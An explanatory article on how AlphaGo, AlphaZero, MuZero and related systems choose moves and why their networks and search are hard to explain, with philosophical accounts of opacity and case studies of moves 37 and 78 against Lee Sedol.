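# Why the behaviour of AlphaGo and other deep reinforcement learning systems is hard to explain

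## How AlphaGo and its successors choose a move

AlphaGo is a computer program that DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, built to play the board game Go. In October 2015 it became the first program to beat a professional player on the full-sized board without a handicap, and five months later it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. DeepMind followed it with AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero in 2017 and MuZero in 2019, each of which started from less human knowledge than the one before. All four use deep reinforcement learning, in which engineers train a neural network by trial and error so that actions followed by reward become more likely. The engineers can read every number inside these programs but cannot fully explain why the programs choose a particular move. Understanding why requires knowing what those numbers are and how the programs use them to choose a move.

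In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19×19 grid. A group of stones with no empty point beside it is removed, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. The game is difficult because there are so many possible continuations. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced AlphaGo, gives about 250 legal moves per position and a game length of about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 for chess. That makes roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible sequences of moves in Go and 10¹²³ in chess, too many for any computer to search in either game.

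A program therefore has to cut the search down. It can reduce the depth of the search by stopping well before the end of the game and estimating who is winning, and reduce the breadth by examining only the plausible moves in each position. Chess programmers wrote both shortcuts by hand. The 2016 version of Stockfish, a leading chess engine, scored a position by adding up features such as material, pawn structure and king safety, each with its own weight, so a person could see which features contributed most to the score. Go is so subtle, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), that no scientist found heuristics that worked, and programs had to learn the knowledge from games.

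### Weights, activations and training

A neural network is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. For a Go program, the input list encodes the board, for example with a 1 for each point that holds a black stone and a 0 for every other point. The calculation runs in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and passes on the sum, usually after replacing a negative sum with zero. The number a unit produces for a particular board is its activation. Suppose a unit has the weights 0.5, −2 and 0.3. With the inputs 1, 0 and 1, its activation is 0.8. If the middle input becomes 1 as well, the sum drops to −1.2 and the activation is zero. Once training has set the weights, they stay the same while the activations vary from position to position.

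The networks in AlphaGo and its successors are convolutional. Each layer has a couple of hundred filters, which are small sets of weights that typically cover a patch of 3×3 points. The network applies each filter across the whole board, so it can detect a pattern it learned in one corner in the others too. Later layers combine the patterns from earlier ones into larger patterns.

The weights start out random, and a training program adjusts them without a person choosing their values. For each weight, the program works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the error in the output. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this, often millions of times. In supervised learning, every example comes with a right answer, such as the move a human expert played, and the error is the distance from that answer. Reinforcement learning provides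 no right answer for individual steps, only a reward, which in Go is +1 for a won game and −1 for a lost one. In the simplest version, training makes every move of the winner more likely and every move of the loser less likely. Many bad moves occur in won games and so are wrongly reinforced, but over a great many games these errors largely cancel out. Training produces weights that win games, but no record of why each weight has the value it does.

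### AlphaGo, step by step

AlphaGo's first component was a policy network, which gives each legal move a probability. Silver and colleagues trained this 13-layer network to predict the human's next move, using about 30 million positions from 160,000 games between highly ranked players on KGS, an online Go server. It predicted the move correctly in 57 per cent of positions held back from training, while the best program from any other group had reached 44.4 per cent. Besides what it learned from human games, the first AlphaGo had some human Go knowledge built into its input. The network's 48 input grids of numbers included how many stones a move would capture and whether a "ladder", a chase that can run across the whole board, would succeed.

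The team also trained a much cruder policy that used only small local patterns of stones. It predicted just 24.2 per cent of human moves, but it picked a move in two microseconds, compared with three milliseconds for the policy network. At that speed, a program can run thousands of rollouts, each playing the game out to its end, before choosing a move.

The next stage was self-play, in which the system generated training games by playing against itself. A copy of the policy network played about 1.28 million games in a day, and training adjusted its weights to favour moves that led to wins. Its opponents were randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, because a network that plays only its latest version may learn tricks that don't work against other opponents. The improved network beat the original in more than 80 per cent of their games. It also won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi,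 the strongest open-source Go program of the time, without looking ahead, while Pachi ran 100,000 simulations per move.

The value network estimates the expected result from a position as a single number. An early version trained on complete human games memorised how those games had ended, because successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. Silver and colleagues then generated more than 30 million self-play games and trained the network on one position from each. The error was then 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones. One evaluation by the finished network was nearly as accurate as the average of 100 playouts with the strong policy network, and used one fifteen-thousandth of the computation.

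Monte Carlo tree search combines these parts. It builds a tree of possible continuations, with the current position at the root and a branch for each move, by running many thousands of simulations. In each simulation, the program starts at the root and repeatedly takes the move that scores highest under a selection rule, until it reaches the edge of the tree. It evaluates the position there with both the value network and a rollout, and averages the two results. It then goes back up the path, adding one to each move's visit count and updating that move's mean value. Once a move has enough visits, the program adds the resulting position to the tree, and the policy network gives each move from there a starting probability.

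When its search time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. Silver and colleagues preferred this to playing the move with the highest mean value because a few outliers can distort a mean. The path of most-visited moves down the tree is called the principal variation, and it is the search's estimate of the best play for both sides.

To measure what each part contributed, the team played versions of AlphaGo with parts removed against one another and rated them on the Elo scale, where a lead of 230 points corresponds to a 79 per cent chance of winning. The complete program on one machine reached 2,890. Without the value network it fell to 2,416, and without rollouts to 2,177. The policy network without search reached 1,517. How well a component plays alone is evidently a poor guide to its contribution to the full program. The policy network that had improved through self-play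 was the stronger player, but AlphaGo unexpectedly did better when the network that imitated humans guided the search. Silver and colleagues presumed that this was because humans pick a wider range of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

### AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, October 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which trained without human games. The program started from random weights and received only the rules, the stones on the board over the last eight positions and the colour to play. It dropped the hand-built input features and the rollouts, and it replaced the separate policy and value networks with one network that produced both outputs.

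The larger change was to put the search inside the training. In every position of a self-play game, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations. The resulting visit counts, turned into proportions π, usually pointed to much stronger moves than the network's own probabilities p, because the search had looked ahead and the bare network had not. Training therefore pulled p towards π, and pulled the value estimate v towards the actual result z. In symbols, it reduced the quantity

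(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the error in predicting the result. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities match those of the search, and the third keeps the weights θ from growing large (its c is a small constant unrelated to the c in the selection rule below). A better network improves the search, which supplies better targets for the next round of training. Random noise in the starting probabilities ensured that the search occasionally tried moves to which the network had assigned probabilities near zero.

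After three days of training, in which it played 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. For comparison, the team trained a network of identical design on human games. This network predicted professionals' moves more often than the self-taught one did (54.3 per cent of positions against 49.0), but it lost to the self-taught player before that player had completed a day of training. Silver and colleagues took this as a sign that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy different in kind from human play. Since the network that better predicted professionals' moves was the weaker player, explaining AlphaGo Zero's moves in an expert's terms may miss some of what makes them strong.

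*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which generalised AlphaGo Zero's method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. AlphaGo Zero relied on a Go position staying equivalent when the board is rotated or mirrored. Chess and shogi lack that symmetry, so AlphaZero did not use it. AlphaZero also estimated an expected result that allows for draws, and it updated one network continually, whereas AlphaGo Zero replaced its network only when a new version beat the old one by a clear margin. The team trained a separate network for each of the three games but kept almost all settings the same. In chess, AlphaZero overtook the program Stockfish after four hours of training, with 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generating the games. It then played 100 match games against Stockfish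 and lost none. *Learning to Play* credits AlphaZero as the first program to be both general and strong.

AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish. Silver and colleagues called this more selective approach arguably more "human-like". The likeness is in how few positions the program examines. Its choice of positions depends on its weights, and the comparison with a human player doesn't help explain that choice.

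The size of the network gives an idea of what a reader of the weights would face. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, set out the chess version in detail. Its input is a grid of 8×8×119 numbers, which encodes the current position, the seven before it and details such as castling rights. There follow 20 residual blocks, if one counts the plain convolutional block at the entrance as the first. A residual block computes a correction and adds it to what it received:

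zˡ = ReLU(zˡ⁻¹ + g(zˡ⁻¹))

Here zˡ stands for the activations after block l, g for the two convolutions inside the block, and ReLU for the step that sets negative numbers to zero. Each block ends in 8×8×256 = 16,384 activations, or 256 for every square of the board. Counting only the ends of the blocks, a single position produces 327,680 activations, and the convolutions that produce them contain more than 22 million weights. The last block feeds two outputs. The policy output has 73 numbers for each of the 64 squares, one for each way a piece might leave that square, and the value output is one number.

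AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to work out which position follows from a move. MuZero, described by Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaces the rules with three learned functions. The first turns the board, or the screen of a video game, into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a candidate move and produces the next hidden state and any immediate reward. The third computes a policy and a value from a hidden state. The functions are trained only to predict policy, value and reward accurately, so the hidden state need not correspond to a board. MuZero nevertheless matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it in Go, and set a new record for average performance across 57 Atari video games.

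MuZero's calculations are harder to follow than AlphaZero's. A person can set up any position from AlphaZero's search tree on a board and look at it, but MuZero's tree consists of hidden states. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that a hidden state "has no semantics of environment state attached to it".

DeepMind has not released the weights of AlphaGo or AlphaZero, so outside researchers mostly work with two open systems of the same design. Leela Chess Zero, or Lc0, is a free chess engine modelled on AlphaZero. Volunteers started it in 2018 and donate computer time for its self-play games. Its newer networks replace convolutional blocks with transformers, the architecture behind language models. KataGo, which the programmer David Wu released in 2019, plays Go. Besides the policy and the result, it learns to predict the final score and which player will own each point of the board, which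 speeds up its training. Anyone can download either system, give it a position, and inspect or alter its activations.

### The rule that steers the search

In all these programs the policy and the value meet in the rule by which the search picks the next move to explore. For every legal move in a position it computes

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

and follows the move with the highest score. Q is the mean value of the positions that the search has so far reached through the move. P is the probability that the policy network gives the move. N is the number of visits that all moves in the position have received together, and n is the number that this move has received. The constant c sets how much weight exploration carries, and AlphaGo used a value of 5 in its match against Fan Hui, the European champion whom it beat in October 2015.

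Q is higher for moves that have turned out well. The rest of the expression is a bonus, which is larger for moves that the policy network rates highly and that the search has rarely visited. Each visit to a move reduces its bonus, because n is in the denominator, and each visit to any other move increases it a little, because N grows.

In this example, c = 1, Q runs from 0 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win), and the search has made N = 100,000 visits, nearly all to one move. The search has not yet visited another move, which the policy network gave a probability of 1 in 10,000. Because that move has no results of its own, its Q starts at the value of the parent position, here 0.50, as in some open-source engines.

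| Move | P | n | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 0.6 | about 100,000 | 0.52 | 0.6 × 316 / 100,001 ≈ 0.002 | 0.522 |
| Untried move | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.0001 × 316 / 1 ≈ 0.032 | 0.532 |

The next simulation goes to the untried move, even though the policy network gave it a very low probability and the favourite has the better record. If the search had stopped at 10,000 visits, with the same values, the favourite would have scored 0.526 and the other move 0.510, and the program would never have tried it. The two scores cross at about 51,000 visits, so a real search with these values would have tried the move somewhat earlier than the table shows. At AlphaZero's speed in chess, going from 10,000 visits to 100,000 takes little more than a second.

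The next step depends on the resulting evaluation. If the value is 0.50 again, the bonus halves, the score falls to 0.516 and the search returns to the favourite. If nothing else changed, it would not try the move again until the total passed 180,000 visits. If the value is 0.60, the score becomes 0.616, and the search spends every further simulation on the move for as long as its mean stays above roughly 0.522. Those simulations go deeper and find better replies for the opponent, which may lower the mean again. The program will play this move only if its visits exceed the favourite's 100,000. The match version of AlphaGo kept searching whenever the most-visited move was not the one with the highest value.

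Small conventions can change which move the search explores next. AlphaGo Zero measures Q from −1 to +1 and starts every untried move at 0, the value of an even game. On that scale the favourite's Q of 0.52 becomes 0.04. With c still at 1, its score of 0.042 beats the untried move's 0.032, so the search would have stayed with the favourite. Engineers choose c to suit the scale, and no principle of Go determines either one. DeepMind tuned c for AlphaGo Zero by automatic optimisation.

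A real tree contains such contests at every position, not just the root. Andy Okun, who covered DeepMind's 2017 Go summit in Wuzhen, China, reported that the version of AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol looked 50 moves deep and studied 100,000 moves a second. An evaluation deep in the tree changes the average values of all the moves leading to it, which affects which moves later simulations explore.

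Search makes AlphaGo Zero much stronger. Silver and colleagues entered its network in a tournament without search, playing whichever move it rated most probable, and it reached an Elo rating of 3,055, a little below the AlphaGo of 2015. With five seconds of search per move, the same network reached 5,185, on a scale where a 200-point lead means a 75 per cent chance of winning. Search mattered less in Atari games, where Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero played well with a single simulation and stopped improving at around 100. An explanation of a move in Go or chess therefore has to cover both the network's estimates and how the search used them over thousands of simulations. McGrath and colleagues studied only AlphaZero's network, which they regarded as the "intuitive" side of its chess, and left the search's calculations for later work.

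## What it means to call such a system opaque, and what makes it so

A system is opaque when people cannot explain its behaviour in terms they can use, even with full access to it. KataGo is opaque in this sense, although anyone who downloads it can print its weights, record every activation and replay every simulation that led to a move. An explanation is an account of why the system produced a given output, in terms that its audience understands. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how the system's internal computation produces its output, so opacity falls as interpretability rises.

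Opacity in this sense differs from secrecy. If DeepMind published AlphaZero's weights, AlphaZero would still be about as hard to explain as KataGo, whose weights are public. In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three forms of opacity: secrecy by companies and states, the technical illiteracy of most people who face an algorithm, and a mismatch between the mathematics of machine learning and the way people reason. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, likewise sets aside secrecy and illiteracy to study the opacity that troubles skilled people even when they can see the whole system.

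The difficulty does not come from randomness either. McGrath and colleagues report that during self-play training, AlphaZero drew its first thirty moves at random, in proportion to their visit counts, and then always played the most-visited move. With all such randomness switched off and the simulations run one after another, the program returns the same move whenever it gets the same position, but that move is no easier to explain. A program that picks legal moves by rolling dice, though entirely random, is easy to explain.

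The dice program also shows that opacity differs from unpredictability. A system is predictable to the extent that people can foresee what it will do in given conditions, whether or not they understand why. Nobody can foresee the dice program's next move, although everybody understands how it chooses. A second copy of AlphaZero with the same settings would predict the original's next move perfectly but would not explain it. The two properties still affect each other. Vouros (2023), in *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argues that people who understand an agent's objectives and abilities can estimate how it will act in circumstances they have not yet seen. A copy, by contrast, gives predictions only for the positions someone enters into it.

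### What kind of understanding is missing

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that researchers called their models interpretable without defining the term, and meant several different things by it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still describes the concept as ill-defined and sorts models by the three kinds of transparency that Lipton distinguished. He wrote about supervised learning and excluded reinforcement learning, but his distinctions also apply to a trained game-playing network. Creel instead divides transparency by the level at which a person understands a program.

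| Kind of transparency | What people would be able to do | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Simulatability (Lipton) | Work through the whole calculation in reasonable time | No |
| Decomposability (Lipton) | Give each input, weight and step an intuitive meaning | For the inputs; for few of the weights |
| Algorithmic transparency (Lipton) | Understand the training procedure and prove where it will end up | The procedure is public, but there is no such proof |
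| Functional transparency (Creel) | State the rules by which the system turns input into output | For the search; only in small part for the network |
| Structural transparency (Creel) | Show how the code carries out those rules | For the search; hardly for the network |
| Run transparency (Creel) | Reconstruct one particular run, with its hardware and data | Yes, if someone logs it |

The largest gap is in functional transparency. Creel points out that a machine-learning system involves two algorithms, the one that guides the learning and the one that the system learns. Engineers wrote AlphaZero's learning algorithm and can state it, but they cannot state the procedure that the trained network uses to turn a position into a policy and a value. One kind of transparency does not guarantee the others, so engineers could have a perfect log of a game and still be unable to state that procedure.

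Much of the philosophical debate about opacity goes back to a definition that Paul Humphreys gave for computer simulations. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes such knowledge impossible. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that the definition does not settle which elements are relevant. People can know all the elements if these are large and few, but not if they are single additions in the computation, and it is doubtful that each addition matters.

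AlphaZero illustrates this objection well. At the coarsest level it consists of a policy, a value and a search, as everyone in the field knows. At the finest level it consists of multiplications, none of which is interesting alone. People lack a description between these levels, where a chess player would talk about a pinned knight. Beisbart proposes to call a method opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition centres on understanding, which Humphreys's definition leaves out.

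### The argument for opacity

The argument that AlphaZero and related systems are opaque rests on five premises, some stronger than others. Each has been challenged or is open to challenge.

Training sets the weights, so no part of the network comes with a documented purpose. By contrast, Stockfish 8, the 2016 chess engine, has a hand-written evaluation whose terms include material, king safety, mobility, threats, passed pawns and space, according to McGrath and colleagues. The engine computes most of them separately for White and Black, subtracts one value from the other, and adjusts the result for the phase of the game. If material contributes +1.0, king safety +0.5, mobility −0.2 and everything else nothing, the total is +1.3 in White's favour. A reader can see that the extra pawn accounts for most of this total, and can delete the king safety term, which lowers it to +0.8. AlphaZero's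 value output is also a single number, but nobody wrote down a list of terms that add up to it.

The contrast between hand-written programs and trained networks is one of degree. Stockfish's developers tuned many of its numbers by playing test games, and large programs accumulate what Creel, following earlier work on climate models, calls kludges, local fixes that make the program run but have no basis in theory. A network's weights also have a purpose, since training adjusted every one of them to reduce the error. But all 22 million weights share that purpose, so it doesn't explain what any one of them does, whereas a reader who sees a term named "king safety" knows where to look, even if somebody tuned its size by experiment. The contrast no longer applies to Stockfish itself, because its developers added a neural network to the evaluation in 2020 and later removed the hand-written terms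 altogether.

The next premise concerns how a network stores information. It spreads a piece of information over many activations, and a single activation can serve several features, where a feature is any property of the input that the network represents. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, set out the usual model. The activations h of a layer are a sum

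h = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₖfₖ + b

in which each f is a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across the activations that stands for one feature, each a is the strength of that feature in the present input, and b is a constant. One might expect a layer with n activations to have room for at most n features. If most features are absent from most inputs, however, the network can fit in many more, by giving them directions that overlap a little. This is superposition. The overlap has a cost, because a feature i that is present adds a false signal to the reading of another feature j, equal to aᵢ times the overlap of their two directions.

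In an invented example, a layer of two units represents three features, A, B and C, as directions 120 degrees apart. We can read off each feature by measuring how far the activations point in its direction and replacing a negative result with zero.

| Features present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Reading of A | Reading of B | Reading of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
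| A at half strength | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Two units can store three features without error as long as only one feature occurs at a time. When A and B occur together, each reads at half its true strength. Unit 1 shows 0.5 both when A is present at half strength and when A and B are both fully present, so a person looking at that unit alone cannot tell which is the case. A layer of AlphaZero has 16,384 activations, and nobody has a list of the features.

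Superposition in game-playing networks is a plausible inference from work on other networks. In a study of whether superposition makes networks easy to fool, Gorton and Lewis trained toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. The rarer the features were in the data, the more of them the network stored per unit. They could measure this exactly because they had chosen the features themselves. Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so for ResNet18, which classifies photographs, they relied on an indirect indicator. The inference to AlphaZero rests on its similar construction, since it also consists of residual blocks.

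Information spread across a network's activations can still be read. Probes, which are small models trained to read a chosen piece of information from those activations, have recovered many human chess concepts from AlphaZero. This is a stronger objection to calling such a system opaque, but a probe finds only what someone has chosen to look for. It doesn't give a meaning to each activation or show how much other information the activations contain.

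The third premise is that there is no reason to expect a network trained by self-play to contain human categories. Before 2021, researchers had found understandable units in several networks, including one in an image classifier that responded to mountain tops or snow. McGrath and colleagues saw two reasons why such findings might not extend to AlphaZero. First, the earlier networks had learned from data that humans produced, often with human labels, while AlphaZero learned without human games or labels. Second, none of the earlier networks exceeded human performance. The premise applies less well to the original AlphaGo, which learned from human games and used some hand-built Go knowledge.

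A self-taught network may represent some human categories because the game itself favours them. A king under attack matters to any strong chess player, however that player learned, so a network trained to predict results may well represent king safety. The success of probes supports this. In 2017, *AlphaGo knows how to play Go extremely well now, or does it?*, from the Dutch research project on responsible intelligent systems, REINS, argued that all the knowledge in the new self-taught version of AlphaGo was implicit, and that people could extract it only by playing against the machine. The probes show that this went too far. Still, someone has to test for each human category, and nothing in the training ensures that these categories cover everything the network uses.

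Even a complete explanation of the network would leave the search unexplained. In AlphaZero's self-play, each move followed 800 simulations, so a single move could involve about 262 million activations, counting only those at the ends of the network's blocks. Vouros lists this kind of entanglement among the special difficulties of deep reinforcement learning, where several opaque models interact before the system acts.

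AlphaZero's search adds to the system's opacity mainly because it averages network values that people can't explain. Other aspects of the search are easy to inspect: humans wrote its rule, the computer can save every visit count, and the principal variation looks like the explanation a player would give (if I go here, you go there). Stockfish 8 examined far more positions than AlphaZero, yet few people called it a black box. It passes the score of the best line back unchanged, so its score for a move comes from one position at the end of that line. A person can set up that position and read the named terms in its evaluation, and can check a rejected move by looking at the reply that refutes it. AlphaZero averages the network's values over all the positions it reached through a move, so no single position determines the result, and each value in the average is itself a number without named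 terms. If people could explain those values, they could also understand the visit counts, though there would still be a lot of them to read.

The last and most far-reaching premise is that a description short enough for a person to grasp may leave out what makes the play strong. A common technique is to approximate a complicated model with a simpler one, such as a decision tree. In *Domain-Level Explainability*, Andrulis, Meyer and colleagues (2020) think it unlikely that superhuman strategies would survive such simplification in any meaningful form. They also note that rules which people can read one at a time become incomprehensible in large numbers. Lipton had already objected to calling some types of model interpretable by nature, because a very deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network. The paper by Andrulis and colleagues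 is a position paper, written partly at Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, and it offers no experiment to support its prediction about superhuman strategies.

The practice of science and teaching counts against this premise, because both leave out detail to bring out what matters. A coach can explain why a move wins without reproducing a grandmaster's memory. But the premise is only that a short description *may* lose the program's strength, which can be tested by having someone play by the description and measuring the result. AlphaGo Zero's drop in rating without search suggests how large the loss can be, since even a flawless description of the network alone would describe a much weaker player. A partial account can still be true and useful for a single move, but it doesn't explain why the program beats everyone.

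The premises support only the conclusion that a system trained in this way comes without an explanation of its behaviour, and that people who want one have to discover it by research. They do not prove that no explanation exists.

### A printout and a tablebase

Printed at 5,000 numbers to a page, the 22 million weights of AlphaZero's chess network would fill about 4,400 pages. Since the network applies nearly every weight at each of the 64 squares, evaluating a single position takes about 1.4 billion multiplications. A person doing one multiplication a second without stopping would need about 45 years to evaluate one position, and about 36,000 years to complete the 800 simulations behind one move of self-play. Creel argues more generally that a person examining a long program step by step could die before finishing, even though each step is transparent.

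Lack of time is only half of the problem. An immortal reader who finished the calculation would know every element of the process and could confirm that the network gives a certain knight move a probability of 0.31, but she still couldn't explain why. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg's remark that a computer following every molecule in a glass of water would leave its owner with a "mountain of computer tape" and no way to recognise turbulence or temperature in it. McGrath and colleagues use the example of an image with scrambled pixels, which contains exactly as much information as the original but is far harder for people to understand. *Seeing without knowing*, an article on holding algorithms to account, likewise warns against equating seeing a system with knowing how it works. The full calculation gives the reader complete access to the network but no usable explanation,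 so the network remains opaque by the definition above.

An endgame tablebase, by contrast, works by a method that can be explained in a paragraph. For every chess position with at most a handful of pieces (seven in the largest complete tablebases), it lists whether the position is won, drawn or lost, and usually how far away the end is. To build it, a program first marks every position in which the side to move is checkmated as lost. It then works backwards, marking a position as won if some move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and as lost if every move leaves the opponent in a won one. It repeats this until no more positions can be marked, and the rest are draws. To play, the program looks up the position after each legal move and chooses the fastest win or the longest defence.

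The resulting play is perfect and often baffling. Some wins take more than 500 moves, and for long stretches even a grandmaster can't make out a plan. The difficulty lies in chess itself, not in the program. People know the program's algorithm, its code and how it ran, so it is transparent in all three of Creel's senses. If someone asks why it moved the king to one square and not another, the complete answer is that this move forces mate in, say, 213 moves and every alternative takes longer.

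Some of the rival definitions also classify the tablebase differently. Beisbart discusses a proposal by Juan Durán and Nico Formanek that a computation is opaque if humans cannot check its correctness by hand. The seven-piece tables cover hundreds of trillions of positions, so by that definition a tablebase is as opaque as AlphaZero. If opacity is defined as a lack of understanding, the tablebase is less opaque than AlphaZero, because a method only a few lines long explains every entry.

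"Every alternative takes longer" is no explanation for a chess student who wants to play the endgame well, so whether an explanation is "in terms they can use" depends on the use. An engineer checking the program needs only the method, but the student needs a plan, which neither the engineer nor the program can supply. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, observes that writers sometimes treat opacity as a property of AI systems and sometimes as the situation of the people who face them. The tablebase example suggests considering both who is asking and whether knowing the system better would help.

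People who marvel at a move by AlphaGo often conflate the difficulty of Go with the difficulty of explaining the network. Move 37 in the second game against Lee Sedol, which Andrulis and colleagues cite as an example of a superhuman strategy, was hard to understand partly because Go is hard. A player who later works out what the move achieves has learned something about Go, but may still not know which computation in the network led to it. Even obvious moves leave this question open. If AlphaZero recaptures a queen in chess, every beginner knows why the move is good, but how the network came to give it a high probability needs research just as much as it would for a brilliant move.

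### Is the opacity permanent?

Humphreys regarded most processes in computational science as essentially opaque, because no person or group of people can examine and justify every step. In earlier work that Creel quotes, he concluded that scientists must stop insisting on transparency and improve their models by trial and error. Creel calls this conclusion premature. Scientists, engineers and the people affected by a system all have good reasons to want transparency, such as detecting errors, and they can often get the kind they need for a particular task even when they can't get complete transparency.

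Others have objected to the word "essentially". Beisbart reports Julian Newman's view that suitably constructed software can avoid opacity. This works better for simulations than for networks, because people don't write a network's weights the way they write a simulation's code. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees and is tied to scientific practice, so it can change as the practice does. Humphreys himself allowed that if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that scientists now have to simulate, the relation between those models and their applications would no longer be opaque.

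Part of the disagreement comes from not specifying what is supposed to be permanent. A network of this size will never be simulatable, because no improvement in tools will let a human carry out 1.4 billion multiplications in reasonable time. Lipton adds that humans have none of his three kinds of transparency either, which suggests that useful explanations may be possible without transparency. Researchers may still be able to describe what the network has learned in terms of plans and threats, but this depends on their tools and on whether the network's computation has a structure that people can grasp. This is why McGrath and colleagues thought it worth testing AlphaZero for human concepts first. They expected further study to achieve little if there were no correspondence at all.

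A readable description from which a person or a simple program could play at AlphaZero's level would show that the system's opacity was temporary. Showing that the opacity is permanent would take a proof that no short description of such play exists, and nobody has one for chess or Go. Repeated failure to find a description would not be enough, because the next method might succeed.

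## Explaining a single move

People might hope to explain one of AlphaGo's moves even without a short description of how it plays in general. Such an explanation should say why the program chose that move over the others a player would have considered, not just show that the move was good. It should also be faithful, meaning that it describes the computation that produced the move. A commentator can easily offer a sound reason that played no part in the program's calculation.

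A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this and not that?" Andrulis and colleagues consider such explanations especially useful for experts who know their own field but not machine learning. They note that only three of the thirteen papers in one review of explanation methods for reinforcement learning offered such explanations. Vouros writes that detailed figures are useful to engineers but do not give a system's operators a qualitative understanding of why it makes a decision or refrains from one.

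The best-documented decisions come from the five games that AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in Seoul in March 2016, four of which AlphaGo won. The two moves players still discuss most are AlphaGo's move 37 in game two and Lee's move 78 in game four, which AlphaGo failed to handle.

### Move 37

AlphaGo played Black in game two. Its move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone, on the side facing the centre, to press it towards the edge. Players learn to play shoulder hits on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo played this one on the fifth, which is traditionally thought to give the opponent too much secure territory between the stone and the edge.

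David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, recalled in a 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast that shocked Go players wondered whether the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. Others suspected a glitch, according to Quartz's *It's not a human move*. Michael Redmond, the professional who commentated in English, called the move "creative" and "unique". Lee took unusually long to answer it.

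AlphaGo's developers could not explain the move either. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of first-hand stories about surprising AI behaviour, includes the recollections of Marc Lanctot, who watched the game from DeepMind's London office. His colleague Lucas Baker, who knew both Go and the program well, was narrating. Baker paused, then said he would not expect such a move in a human game. The room spent the next hour or two "discussing and rationalizing" what AlphaGo's plan might be. They could judge from the board whether a proposed plan made sense, but not whether it had anything to do with AlphaGo's choice.

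Experts also disagree about how much the move achieved. Silver says it made a pattern in the middle of the board that ended up winning the game. An Younggil, a professional who reviewed the match, called it "a rare and intriguing shoulder hit" but thought Lee's answer was "exquisite". He believed the lead changed several times before the endgame.

After the game, Silver went through AlphaGo's calculations in the control room. Wired reported that spring that the policy network had given move 37 a probability of about 1 in 10,000. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019), which draws on a Wired article, instead gives a figure close to one in ten million for both move 37 and move 78. The 1 in 10,000 figure is more credible because it comes from Silver's check of the records, and DeepMind also published the same figure for move 78.

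This number is an estimate of how likely a human was to play the move, though people easily mistake it for AlphaGo's confidence in the move. The policy network that guided AlphaGo's search imitated strong human players, so a very low output means that such players would hardly ever choose this move in this position. The search eventually tries even improbable moves, and it visited the shoulder hit more than any other move despite the low estimate.

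The records show that AlphaGo did not simply imitate human play here, and that its simulations outweighed the policy network's first estimate. They do not show what about the positions after the shoulder hit led the program to rate them so highly.

Even this much depends on AlphaGo's training on human games, which made 1 in 10,000 an estimate of how likely a person was to play the move. AlphaGo Zero trained without human games, so if it gave a move the same probability, nobody could conclude anything about human players. In *How to Make AlphaGo's Children Explainable*, Park (2022) considers the suspicion that DeepMind made the later programs harder to explain by merging the policy and value networks. On this view, the first AlphaGo's policy network resembles a person who thinks up hypotheses, and its value network resembles a person who picks the best one. Park concedes that nobody has proved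 the first AlphaGo to be more explainable than its successors. The merged network also still has separate policy and value outputs, so an analyst loses little from the merger and more from the removal of human games.

### Move 78

In game four AlphaGo again had Black. At move 78 Lee wedged a white stone between black ones near the centre. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, wrote on Twitter during the game that AlphaGo had made its mistake in reply, on move 79. Its value network estimated its chance of winning at about 70 per cent at that point, and the estimate fell sharply only at around move 87. AlphaGo therefore chose moves 79, 81, 83 and 85 on the basis of an estimate that was far too high.

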